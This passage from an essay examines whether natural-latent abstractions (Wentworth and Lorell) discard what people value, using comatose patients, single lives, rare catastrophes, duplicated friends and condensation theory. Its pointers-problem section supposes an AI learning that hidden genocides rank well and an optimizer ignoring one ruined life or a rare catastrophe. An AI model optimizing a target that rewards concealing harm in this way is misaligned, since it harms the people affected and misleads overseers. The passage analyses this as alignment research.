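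Following a command isn't the same as feeling something, and the study did not test for pain or distress. As Hawkins explains, experts disagree about which patients can suffer. A task force in 1994 held that patients in a persistent vegetative state cannot be conscious of pain, while other researchers think deeper brain structures may be enough for feelings of some kind. Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. Some of these patients grimace or cry, which many clinicians regard as a reflex without conscious pain.

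Hawkins concludes that clinicians should presume every such patient is conscious, whatever the scans show, and should strongly consider pain relief for all of them. This is decent evidence for premise 2, that what people value depends partly on discarded detail. A doctor who gives pain relief to someone who shows no sign of pain, and may never show relief, must care about something other than the patient's behaviour.

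A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 post imagines a human and an AI that make the same predictions about some future observations. The AI could collect the observations, and the human could in principle work out any redundant variable from the AI's latent alone, because a mediator determines everything redundant. The "remaining challenge", according to the commenter, is that humans often care about things that observations from typical sensors don't even approximately determine.

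The reply, apparently from one of the post's authors, begins with "Yes" and then says that the theorems don't always tolerate small differences between the two sets of predictions, which is a separate problem. One word is weak evidence of what the authors think about feelings, but the commenter's description fits the ward well if the typical sensors are a camera and a microphone. The AI could record every patient perfectly and pass on everything the recordings have in common, and the human would still not know which patients were aware. Values that are latent variables in a person's own world model, as in the pointers problem, may be of this kind, because such variables need not be readable from anyone's sensors.

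### States that no single brain region reveals

A feeling might also be synergistic over brain regions, meaning that it depends on the overall pattern of activity, and the activity in any single region provides no information about it.

Suppose a brain has three regions, each independently active or inactive with equal probability. The person is content if an odd number of regions is active and miserable otherwise. As with the XOR of two coin flips, the natural latent over the regions is empty, and knowing the states of any two regions doesn't help predict the mood. Switching any one region on or off changes the person from content to miserable or back, but a target built from this latent would be the same in both cases.

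The parts can also be snapshots of the whole brain at different times. If the activity changes unpredictably between snapshots, except that regions always switch in pairs, an odd number of active regions stays odd. The mood can then be read from any one snapshot, and given the mood, one snapshot provides no further information about the next. The mood is therefore an exact natural latent over the snapshots. It keeps one of the three bits in each snapshot and discards the other two. If regions could also switch singly, so that each new snapshot was equally likely to have either mood, the latent over snapshots would be empty too.

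Whether the latent contains the mood thus depends on how long the mood lasts, whether it shows and which parts somebody has chosen:

| Parts | Mood that lasts and shows | Mood that lasts but doesn't show | Mood that doesn't last or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of outward signs | Yes | No | No |
| Single brain regions | No | No | No |
| Snapshots of the whole brain | Yes | Yes | No |

This dependence is normal in the theory. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two pistons that push against each other. At equilibrium the gas in both has the same pressure, but the temperatures can differ. Temperature therefore belongs to the latent over regions of gas inside one piston, but not to the latent over the two pistons. They still expect that in most of their examples, many different choices of parts, such as different sets of well-separated chunks of a gas, yield the same latent. In the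 three-region brain, however, reasonable choices of parts yield different latents.

Real feelings are probably not as fragile as this one. The fMRI tests in Bodien and colleagues' study could detect activity in brain regions that the researchers had chosen in advance, so an effort to follow a command is at least partly visible in particular regions. That is evidence against pure synergy, but it doesn't establish redundancy. A response in the regions involved in imagining movement may leave no trace in the regions that process sound, in which case it is private to a few regions, like the purple lines. The latent over brain regions can therefore omit a state that is too spread out for any single region to reveal, or too local to show up in all of them.

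Using snapshots of the whole brain avoids both problems for any feeling that lasts. (Latents over time matter more in the reply that detail has latents of its own.) But it requires recording the whole brain in much more detail than current scanners do for the patients on the ward. Feelings that pass quickly are still lost, including some that people value highly, such as the moment of understanding a proof.

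### A future with everything except experience

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though this isn't true of every component. One of his examples is an agent that has all of human value except that it doesn't value subjective experience. The result is an optimizer without feelings that makes genuine discoveries, which nobody enjoys because "there is no one there to do so". In *In Praise of Boredom*, he also names consciousness, sympathy, and boredom as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the expected value of the future.

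If Yudkowsky is right about this, experience satisfies the strong version of premise 2, because no number of discoveries can make up for its absence. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty has value even with nobody to appreciate it will find the loss serious but perhaps not total. Yudkowsky's argument applies to goals that leave out experience for any reason. He doesn't argue that experience is non-redundant, so the essay supports the claim that omitting experience would be terrible but doesn't show that a natural latent omits it.

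He also considers the reverse case, a mind whose goals cover the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about. Such a mind feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Anyone who tries to preserve feelings by choosing brain snapshots as the parts faces this problem. While the feeling of having helped a friend lasts, the latent over the snapshots contains it, but the latent needn't contain any information about whether the friend exists or is better off. The target would also need parts outside the brain, but the latent over the combined set keeps only what all of them reveal.

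Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether his agent without experience is possible, and whether experience is a counterexample depends partly on the answer. If nothing could behave as people do without feeling anything, enough observations of people's ordinary behaviour would reveal that they have experiences, and the presence of experience would be redundant over those observations. If such an agent is possible, behaviour alone can't establish that a person has experiences. Even if the agent is impossible, though, behaviour might reveal only that a person feels something, and what they would mind losing is usually much more specific.

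## Counterexamples from rare events and particular individuals

In their 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell use three-legged dogs to explain why individual dogs make poor parts. Someone who tried to work out the general properties of dogs from a three-legged dog would get the number of legs wrong, so redundancy fails. They suggest using random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts instead, which approximately satisfies both conditions. They add that weak redundancy expresses the idea more neatly, because the general properties of dogs don't depend on any one dog.

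This is what most people want from a concept of dogs, since nobody should have to revise it when one dog loses a leg. But the dog's owner cares about that particular dog, and the latent over dogs is the same whether that dog is alive or dead. Weak redundancy guarantees this because it requires that the latent can be worked out from the other dogs. The latent therefore can't contain what happened to this dog unless the others carry traces of it.

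### One ruined life among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people have levels of well-being spread evenly between 0, a wretched life, and 1, an excellent one. The parts are the people, and the latent is the general level of well-being in their society, which they reveal only up to sampling error. An even spread from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, so the sampling error of the average is

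0.289 / √1,000 ≈ 0.009.

Even if the happiest person drops from 1 to 0, the average falls by only 0.001, about a ninth of the sampling error. If an optimizer's target is the average rounded to the nearest hundredth, roughly the precision that 1,000 people support, this change leaves its score the same about nine times in ten. The optimizer could ruin 18 average lives before the average fell by as much as the sampling error.

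One life is even harder to detect in a larger population. Its effect on the average shrinks in proportion to the number of people, but the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. The error therefore equals the combined effect of about 580 average lives among a million people, and about 52,000 among eight billion.

The designer could drop the rounding. An optimizer that maximizes the exact average loses 0.001 points by ruining the happiest life, so it won't do that without a compensating gain. However, the exact average isn't a natural latent, because nobody can work out its third decimal place reliably without looking at everyone. Maximizing it would also allow some trades that many people would reject. If ruining one life raised each of the other 999 by 0.0011, the average would go up. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total well-being, would accept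 this trade.

Some values can't be measured by an average. Many people think that nobody should be a slave, and whether a society meets this standard can depend on one person in a thousand. Someone who examined only the other 999 would conclude that everyone was free.

### Bits don't measure stakes

Entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are and on nothing else about them. If a catastrophe has a chance of one in a million, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

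10⁻⁶ log₂ 10⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) log₂ (1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.00002 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate a redundancy error of 0.058 bits for the median of Carol's coin flips. A summary with an error that large could omit all information about whether a catastrophe with a one-in-150 chance happens. It could instead omit all information about 2,700 or so independent catastrophes, each with a one-in-a-million chance.

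A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. It has the same entropy as a one-in-a-million chance of a misprinted stamp. A fair coin flip that decides whether somebody drinks tea or coffee has nearly 47,000 times as much entropy as either.

If the conditions for a natural latent hold exactly and a catastrophe leaves traces everywhere, the latent includes whether it happened, because this can be inferred from every part. If the conditions hold only approximately, the latent can omit this information. Let F record whether the catastrophe has happened. Adding F to a latent or removing it changes each of the errors by at most 0.00002 bits, so both versions fall within any realistic tolerance. Alice's latent might include F while Bob's does not, and the two would still count as approximately the same under the theorem.

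So the definition allows a latent to omit the catastrophe but doesn't require it to. The result about the dog is stronger, because a weakly redundant latent must omit the dog's fate unless the error is large enough to allow including it.

An optimizer can also change the odds. If its actions raise the chance of the catastrophe from one in a million to one in a hundred, the entropy rises to 0.08 bits, and omitting F would no longer count as a small error by Carol's standard. But by then the designer has already chosen the target. If the catastrophe becomes certain, its entropy falls to zero because no uncertainty remains.

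### Tiny mixtures

An improbable alternative can completely change which summary is right. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that agents make exactly the same predictions. In their 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, they consider agents who make almost the same predictions. They had hoped to show that such agents must have almost the same natural latents, but found that this is false.

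In the counterexample, X₁ is a message of a million random bits sent through a channel, and X₂ is the channel's output. If the channel works, X₂ is a copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million fresh random bits. Suppose Alice is almost sure that the channel works, with only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance (about one in a quadrillion) that it is broken, while Bob is equally sure that it is broken.

Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because either end of a working channel reveals it. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends are independent. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The alternative left out in each case involves a million bits, but its probability is one in a quadrillion, so it adds almost nothing to the average.

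Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. That is roughly how much evidence it would take to bring one of them round to the other's view. Each bit that Bob sees arrive correctly doubles his odds that the channel works. The odds are even after 50 such bits and about 1,000 to 1 after 60, by which point his natural latent has gone from nothing to the entire message.

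The post is about translating concepts between minds and doesn't discuss value. Some commenters doubted that the result was a defect. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers model the whole brain. That seems right, but it does little to address the worry about rare catastrophes. A summary can meet the conditions to within a billionth of a bit and still be useless in a world the agent considers possible, and that may be the world in which the most is at stake.

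One possible repair comes from a commenter, who suggests that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the working channel and the broken one, with a probability for each, much as people do with rival hypotheses. Wentworth and Lorell propose another, which is to build the latent by resampling, redrawing each part at random from its distribution given the other parts. The two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the message. An addition to the post proves that a bound of this sort always holds, though it gets looser as the number of parts grows.

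One could also require the latent to stay natural whatever the odds of the alternatives. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, Wentworth and Lorell prove that such a latent is approximately natural under each alternative. This requirement would also make the latent include many rare catastrophes. At even odds, learning whether the catastrophe happens gives one bit of information. If every part reveals it, a latent that omits it leaves the parts sharing that bit, so mediation fails. But someone would still have to think of the catastrophe to include it among the alternatives. Changing the odds also wouldn't make the latent include the three-legged dog's fate, because only one part reveals it, however likely it is.

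### The friend and the duplicate

A dog's owner may not want another dog, even one just like it. Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* discusses a $2.3 million project to clone a dog called Missy, whose owners hoped to go on loving the same qualities in a new animal. Critics called them too sentimental, but Grau suspects the owners weren't sentimental enough, since people who could transfer their love to a copy may never have been attached to Missy herself.

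In Grau's best example, your friend is about to move to a distant planet exactly like Earth. Her life will go just as well there as it would have here, but you will never have contact with her again. An exact physical and psychological duplicate will take over her job and her place in your life. Most people would find this disturbing, even though the friend comes to no harm and the duplicate has every quality they loved in her. If you were the one being replaced and your friend didn't mind, you might well wonder whether she had ever cared about you.

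Grau says something has "unique value" to people when they are reluctant to accept even an exact duplicate of it. Grau thinks this value comes from the thing's relations to other things and, in the case of a loved one, mainly from the history two people share. A child's crude drawing can have unique value despite having little artistic merit. But history doesn't always make a thing irreplaceable. For example, a collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played might not mind which one.

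The example is good evidence that people value individuals in this way, but weaker evidence that they are right to. Grau leaves most of the defence of the second claim to other work.

Derek Parfit thought that a perfect replacement could preserve everything that matters. Parfit (1987) imagines learning that he is about to die, just after a machine has made a replica of him. The replica will look after his children and finish his book. Parfit considers this outcome "about as good as ordinary survival" because what matters is psychological connections, such as memory and character, and the replica has them all. According to *What Matters in Love* (2018), he also thought that our ordinary view of love would survive replication if only one copy existed, but he agreed with Bernard Williams that it would begin to break down if there were several.

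Swapping a friend for an atom-for-atom duplicate is an odd counterexample to natural latents, because it involves no discarded detail in the ordinary sense. Even a target that used all the information about the present would not reflect the loss, and only one that depends on the past could. Using snapshots of the friend over time as the parts doesn't help, since a snapshot of the duplicate looks just like a snapshot of the original. Only a record of the swap itself would show the difference, and that record might exist in just one place.

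### The statue and its successor

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things in general, including those to which nobody is attached, even when something more valuable could replace them. He says that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one wrongly treats the original as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel, 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*).

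A large enough improvement can justify the replacement despite the bias, and the bias doesn't apply to choices between things that don't exist yet. In an example from a discussion under Chappell's *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a museum might happily choose a Picasso over a Tintoretto at the outset, but the bias would count against giving up a Tintoretto it already has.

*Against Conservatism About Value* replies that Cohen has turned a known bias, people's irrational preference for the status quo, into a principle. This bias would make people reluctant to replace the statue even if nothing were wrong with replacing it. The post also describes a person who would live forever but dies after 100 years and is replaced by somebody slightly happier, who is in turn replaced by somebody happier still. If every replacement makes the world worse for as long as the original person would have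 lived, then a world of blissful people at the end of the chain is worse than the original world with one barely happy immortal. A commenter objects that immortality might be worth more than the post allows, since even modest happiness adds up over an endless life.

The charge of bias is hard to dismiss, and Peter Singer made a similar one at the workshop that Chappell describes. Others there tested which cases the intuition covers. A gardener can replace one rosebush with another just as beautiful without obvious harm, though replacing the entire garden seems more of a loss. Hardly anyone feels inclined to preserve valuable things so far away that they could never affect us. Nebel, who is sympathetic to preserving things, gives the example of a pleasant sensation, which nobody has reason to prolong when a better one is available. So some valuable things are replaceable, and Cohen's principle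 looks too broad even if he is right about the statue.

The bias is also hard to quantify. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, reads Cohen as giving existing things some extra value. Suppose the statue is worth 10, its existence adds 2, and the new statue would be worth 11. Keeping the old statue is then better, by 12 to 11. But once the new statue exists, it gets a bonus too, and if that is also 2, it is worth 13. The owner should therefore dread the exchange beforehand but be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks a more promising view is that existing things have a status that people must respect. If so, adding a bonus to an optimizer's target would misrepresent why destroying the statue is wrong.

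Others explain Cohen's cases without his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) points out that someone who wants to maximize value can treat historical significance as a source of value, so the newer statue may not be better overall. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) appeals to the pain people feel when their attachments are severed. Both explanations give the designer of an optimizer a reason to protect old and beloved things, though a perfect swap that nobody discovered would not cause the pain Quigley describes.

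### If a replacement loses nothing

If Parfit is right, Grau's example fails, but an optimizer still has to produce a replica with the friend's memories and character. These are mostly specific to her, so a latent over the population leaves them out. An optimizer targeting that latent could replace her with anyone who fits the general pattern. Parfit would have as much reason as Grau to object, because this would break all the connections he thought worth preserving.

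A utilitarian can go further and accept a stranger in the friend's place, as long as total well-being doesn't fall. This removes much of the objection about particular individuals, because it no longer matters which people make up the population. Ruining the happiest life without replacing it is still a loss, since the total among the 1,000 people drops from 500 to 499. But raising everyone's well-being by 0.01 would add about 10, so a utilitarian can't say that no amount of the target makes up for one ruined life. That claim requires a different moral view, such as that nobody may be a slave however well everyone else is doing.

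The argument about rare catastrophes doesn't depend on any of this, because nobody replaces the eight billion people who die. Utilitarians have particular reason to object to leaving such a catastrophe out of the target, since for them 8,000 expected deaths count the same whether they come from one improbable event or many likely ones.

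## The reply that what people care about is itself redundant

Wentworth's account of human values suggests that people mostly care about things like health, dogs and friendship, which many different minds would recognize. Facts about particular cases, such as a patient's silent pain, the life of one dog or the survival of one friend, would be exceptions. On this view, a natural abstraction already contains what matters about health, dogs and friendship. Premise 2 would then be mostly false, and an optimizer that targets the right abstractions would lose little that anyone values.

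### Why people would value natural abstractions

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth argues that the inputs to human values are variables in people's own world models, not whole states of the world. Most of these variables are ordinary things: "I care about my pants and windows and trees and stuff." He argues that quantum fields can't be the inputs, because the world consisted of them long before anyone's model of it included them.

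A world model also has to fit inside a head, which favors keeping only the summaries that help predict distant things. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives the example of the concept "tree", which leaves out the positions of the cells and the pattern of the bark. His evidence is that many neural networks with different designs, trained only to predict, have a simple internal representation of "tree", sometimes a single neuron.

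In the interview, he makes a similar argument about action. People can change something far away only through influences that persist over that distance, so goals about distant things will tend to be goals about abstractions.

The way children learn words also supports this reply. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into those that show a dog and those that don't. To learn an arbitrary sorting rule, a child would need a label for practically every possible image. But babies learn "apple" from one or two examples, and Wentworth and Lorell put the usual number for a word like "dog" at one to five. Five yes-or-no labels can single out one of at most 32 candidates. So before hearing the word, the child must already have narrowed the possibilities to a small set that includes the adult's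 meaning.

People who have met different dogs also agree about what "dog" means, so they must be able to work out its meaning from many different samples of dogs. This is close to the redundancy condition.

### How confident Wentworth is

In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that this figure covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, and by then he had raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that "human values" as a whole are a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. For example, two societies can share the concept of liberty but disagree about how much else to give up for it.

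The later explanation differs slightly from the original wording. *Alignment By Default* claims that the concept of a human would include what humans value, just as the concept of a tree includes how trees branch. The later claim is only about the inputs to people's values, so it is weaker and easier to believe, but it is enough for the reply. If the latent contains every input to people's values, those values don't depend on discarded detail, however much people disagree about how to weigh the inputs.

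Neither figure is the chance that optimizing for natural abstractions would turn out well. In 2020, Wentworth thought that even if a system had a simple representation of human values, further training had only a 10–20% chance of making those values its goal, which put the chance of the whole path working at about 10%. And even if the things people care about are "mostly" natural abstractions, the objection still succeeds if one in 100 is not and nothing can make up for losing it.

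### Valuing the world and not one's picture of it

Wentworth's own work raises a serious difficulty for this reply. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't happen to show it, so he ranks this world about the same as a similar world without a genocide. If the pictures from another world include mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, he ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to be "under-the-radar".

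He would, of course, prefer no genocide at all. What he values is the state of the world, but his ranking reflects only his estimate of it. If value is a function u of some latent variables Λ, he wants u(Λ) to be high, while the AI learns about

E[u(Λ) | pictures],

which is the average of u over everything the pictures leave open. Hiding the graves raises this average and leaves u(Λ) as low as before.

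People value many things they will never find out about. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, or want a smile to be real and not a rictus grin. People can also value the happiness of others they will never meet or affect, in which case their choices won't reveal that they do. More time to think wouldn't settle these questions, because they would still lack the information they need.

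The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. They would then have to predict all the consequences of each action, using a model of the world that may be wrong. Some actions might not fit into that model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

Looking at the world itself may not be enough for the AI, because the variables in a person's model may not correspond to anything real. A person can value the happiness of ghosts, for example. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, these variables refer to. Natural abstractions are a promising answer for some of them. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and even an alien could discover that examining one tree provides information about others.

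### A shared concept and an unnoticed fact

The same answer applies to the concept of genocide. The many genocides in history have a lot in common, so someone who has studied a few could recognize another. But they couldn't work out from the concept alone whether one is happening now.

Suppose that during a genocide, one in 10,000 pictures from around the world shows some sign of it. A set of 20 pictures would then include a sign about 0.2% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds about whether a genocide is happening would still have an average of 0.999 bits of uncertainty after looking at all 20. The fact that a genocide is happening is therefore far from redundant over sets of this size, even if the concept of genocide is clear to everyone.

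A defender of the reply can ask for larger parts, as with the batches of coin flips. Over sets of 100,000 pictures, the uncertainty falls to about 0.0004 bits. The fact is then redundant, and any natural latent over these sets must very nearly determine it, because a mediator determines everything redundant. A person who spent five seconds on each picture would need almost six days without sleep to view one set, but an AI would not have this difficulty. So if the designer chooses large enough parts, the latent can include even a genocide that nobody has noticed.

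This depends on how many traces the genocide leaves. If the killers, or an optimizer, suppress the evidence until only one picture in ten million shows it, a set of 100,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of including one, and the uncertainty rises back to 0.995 bits. People care just as much about a genocide that leaves few traces.

The argument from limited memory doesn't close this gap. *The Pointers Problem* treats a person's world model as something like a computer program that fills in details only when it needs them, so a person can value the happiness of somebody they have never thought about. The program needs only one definition of "person" and one of "happy", but it can apply them to eight billion people. If each is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, independently of the others, the list of who is happy contains eight billion bits. Limited memory explains why the definitions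 are compact, but it gives no reason to expect the facts people care about to be compact too.

A utilitarian might need only the total from that list, but someone with a missing friend wants to know one particular entry. Even Wentworth's example of caring about "my pants" refers to one pair, and knowing the general concept of pants doesn't help you determine whether that pair still exists.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *The Plan* (2025), a yearly update on their research, makes the related complaint that the theory lumps together objects, such as a particular rigid body, and concepts, such as the cluster of things called trees. The distinction is elementary in formal semantics. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) likewise criticizes the range of worked examples and the hand-waving that connects them to the mathematics. Both complaints seem fair when applied to values, since "people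 care about trees" could mean that they care whether trees exist or that they care about the one in their garden. A couple who carved their initials into that tree would want to keep the pattern of its bark.

### What learning a word can show

A child can learn the name of the family dog, Rex, as quickly as the word "dog", so quick learning doesn't show that a word refers to something many dogs share. Rex stands out because his nose, paws and tail move together and because he looks much the same from day to day. This is also redundancy, but across the parts of one dog's body or the days of his life. The language argument therefore somewhat supports the idea that individuals have their own natural latents. It doesn't show that the latent over dogs contains information about Rex, and someone who has never encountered any trace of him can't learn what his name refers to.

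The argument is weaker for feelings. An adult can teach a child the word "sore" when the child has grazed a knee, because both can see the knee. If a feeling has no outward sign, the adult has nothing to label. People learn the word from cases with visible signs and then apply it to cases without them, such as the pain of a patient who can respond only in a scanner. They learn a shared concept, but they also care about it in cases where nobody can see whether it applies.

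Some feelings may have no word at all. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a dialogue with Lorell, Wentworth claims that any type of high-level structure that is natural for describing fluid flow should match some type of word or short phrase, or else at least one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. Lorell replies that this almost sounds like a denial of "non-linguistic concepts", which he knows is not what Wentworth believes. The claim is about types of structure, such as the kind a noun or a verb describes, so it wouldn't guarantee a word for any particular feeling.

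The words "friendship" and "love" may leave out much of what people value in those relationships. A commenter on Wentworth's *What is the alignment problem* (2025) argues that people can express their most central values only vaguely or incompletely. They feel drawn on by something about another person, and part of the enjoyment is that neither knows what they will find. Two people can both understand the word "friendship" without knowing what either of them sees in a particular friend.

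People's preferences can also depend on much finer distinctions than a word captures. Imagine 1,000 ways of making a noodle dish, of which a diner loves exactly three. There are about 166 million possible sets of three, so the diner would need at least 28 yes-or-no answers to be sure of conveying which three they are. By comparison, one to five examples are enough to teach someone the word "noodles". If the three dishes are simply the saltiest, though, "the saltiest three" conveys the same preference in a few words. Wentworth's position predicts that tastes usually have this kind of structure. They often do, which is why restaurant reviews are useful, but people can rarely tell from a review alone whether they will like the food.

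In the interview, Wentworth accepts that people sometimes have concepts that don't match any natural abstraction. He says the telltale sign is that people use the same word but get confused whenever they talk to each other, because nobody has quite the same concept. He doesn't count the old classification of whales as fish as an example, because a whale is at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster, and people can describe a cluster well without agreeing exactly where it ends. This seems right for "fish", but value can change sharply at a boundary that the description leaves vague. For example, it may matter enormously whether a patient is just inside or just outside the category "conscious".

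Language is also mainly evidence about human minds. The comment on *The Plan* also suggests that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for people but less so for an AI with a different architecture. A child and an adult have similar brains, so the child would learn these words just as quickly even if the concepts stood out only to humans. Trees are better evidence for Wentworth's view, because neural networks quite unlike brains represent them too. *Abstractions are not Natural* belongs to a wider dispute about whether naturalness depends on the observer.

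### What people share and what they value

Wentworth has since become more tentative about human values as a whole. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he writes that nobody really knows what they are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all". He suggests that people look for their own values by imagining things and noticing which ones produce yearning or feel "yummy". His own list includes a great night of dancing, a mathematical theory of the insides of minds, and favourite foods at specific restaurants. When a commenter asks whether values are the feelings or the things that trigger them, he answers that they are the things in the real world and definitely not the feelings, which is also the position of *The Pointers Problem*.

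He doesn't think people can simply report their values. In the AXRP interview, he is "extremely skeptical" of anyone who names kale salad as their favourite food, since they may be saying it to impress. In *What is the alignment problem*, he says that people are often badly wrong about what they value. He also distinguishes values from immediate rewards, describing values as more like the sources that a mind supposes are behind its rewards. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, which he wrote with Lorell, explains how people can learn about values by comparing them to an invented object in a video. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can recognize it from one moment to the next and predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later. By this analogy, one person's values could show up consistently throughout their life without appearing in anyone else's.

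Wentworth contrasts values with what he calls Goodness, the messages people spread about what others should value. He doesn't discuss the problem this contrast creates for the reply. Goodness is highly redundant, because parents, teachers, religious leaders and books all repeat it. A latent over what many people say would therefore contain Goodness more reliably than anybody's private yearnings. The two overlap, especially on loving connection, but they can conflict. In many times and places, Goodness included a rule against men being attracted to men. Sermons and schoolbooks repeated the rule, while a man who hid his attraction might have left no trace of it. An optimizer that targeted the redundant part would have enforced the rule against him.

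A careful observer of such a society could still have learned from enough diaries and letters that some men were attracted to men. The observer would then have had the concept without knowing which men it applied to.

The AI safety researcher davidad is more optimistic than Wentworth. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes how he came to worry much less about existential risk because AI models seem to be grasping a "natural abstraction of the Good". He now thinks it would be a net benefit if current AI agents improved themselves. But if Wentworth's distinction is sound, a model could grasp the Good very well and still miss much of what individuals value.

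*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes a more modest target, a minimal model of what different versions of human values have in common. A commenter objects that this concedes the point, since the natural abstraction is then not the values people would want an AI to optimize. The reply is that the minimal model would still be "existentially safe" as a target. Even if that is true, existential safety is a much lower standard than preserving what people value. If each of 1,000 people cares about ten things and only four are common to everyone, the target leaves out six of the things each person cares about.

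## The reply that detail has latents of its own

Something that only one person in 1,000 cares about is missing from the latent over those 1,000 people, but it may be obvious on almost any day of that person's life. If the parts were that person's days instead of the 1,000 people, the latent could include it. On this view, the detail a natural latent discards depends on the choice of parts, and a latent over different parts may keep it. A target could then depend on several latents over different parts, so premise 1 of the objection, that the target is a function of the natural latent, would constrain the target much less.

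### One chair, two sets of parts

Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post gives the example of a wooden chair. The chair's pieces move together, so anyone who knows its shape and sees where one leg is can work out roughly where the seat and back are. The chair's position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over its pieces at any one moment. Its geometry is a natural latent over time, because one can observe it at any moment and, once it is known, the pieces' positions today provide little information about their positions next year. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that having both latents is, in some sense, what makes the chair a single object.

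Each latent keeps something that the other drops. The latent over time leaves out where the chair stood last Tuesday but includes a dent in the seat, which is visible at every moment after somebody made it. A latent over thousands of chairs would leave out the dent.

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply this to people, but we can easily treat the moments of one life as the parts. With good enough access to a person's brain, we could learn their character and their oldest memories from almost any moment of their adult life. The latent over those moments would then contain much of what Parfit thought mattered in survival. This extends the chair example, and no one has proved it. It is also idealized, because a woman of 20 doesn't have the memories she will form at 40, and she may have lost them by 80. Under full redundancy, a latent over her whole life would contain none of these memories.

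A latent over time is also better at describing what a thing is like than at recording whether it survives. Suppose the parts are ten yearly photographs of the chair, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it burns just before the last one. A photograph of ashes doesn't show the chair's geometry. If the geometry takes 1,000 bits to describe, the last photograph leaves an average of 10 bits of uncertainty about it, so full redundancy fails. Weak redundancy still holds, because the other nine photographs show the geometry. But an exact latent then omits the fire, which only the last photograph shows, just as the latent over dogs omits the fate of one dog, so an optimizer with this latent as its target has no reason to prevent the fire.

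### A folder for every set of parts

Condensation doesn't require choosing new parts for each kind of detail. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a model with many latents that contribute to different subsets of the observed variables.

Each latent is like a folder whose label lists the parts it helps to describe. With two parts there are three possible labels: {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. With n parts there are 2ⁿ − 1, though most of the folders are usually empty. The basic rule is that the folders with part 1 on their labels must together contain enough information to reconstruct part 1 exactly, and likewise for every other part.

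A score then measures how well somebody has sorted the information. To describe a set of parts A, a reader fetches every folder whose label mentions at least one of them. The score is the amount of information they have to fetch:

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T whose label T strictly contains S),

where Y_S is the content of the folder labelled S, and the sum covers every label that shares a part with A. The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches the folder {1} also fetches {1, 2}, so the narrower folder needs to add only what the wider one lacks. A lower score is better, but the score can never be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the parts themselves. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible A.

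There are several ways to sort the art project's 10 shared green bits and two sets of 20 purple bits into folders:

| Contents of the folders | Bits fetched for the first picture | For the second picture | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green in {1, 2}, each picture's purple in its own folder | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Each whole picture in its own folder | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Green and the first picture's purple in {1, 2}, the rest in {2} | 30 | 50 | 50 |
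| Everything in {1, 2} | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest possible score | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. If each whole picture goes in its own folder, a reader who wants both has to fetch the green lines twice. If private lines go in the shared folder, a reader who wants the second picture has to fetch lines that aren't in it. The perfect arrangement keeps all 50 bits, including the 40 that the natural latent discards.

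Eisenstat proved that a perfect condensation exists exactly when two conditions hold. Any single part on a folder's label must be enough to work out the folder's contents, and the folders must be independent of one another except through the folders above them, which have wider labels. With two parts, these conditions amount to redundancy and mediation, so a perfect condensation exists exactly when a natural latent does. Three flips of a coin with unknown bias have neither a perfect condensation nor a natural latent.

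There are further links between the two theories, all of them proved:

- Anyone who has a natural latent with errors of at most ε can build a condensation whose scores are all within 2ε of the minimum. They put the latent in the folder for all the parts, put each part in a folder of its own and leave the other folders empty.
- In an approximate condensation, pick any group of parts and gather every folder that mentions at least two of them. Together, these folders are approximately a natural latent over the group, though only with weak redundancy.
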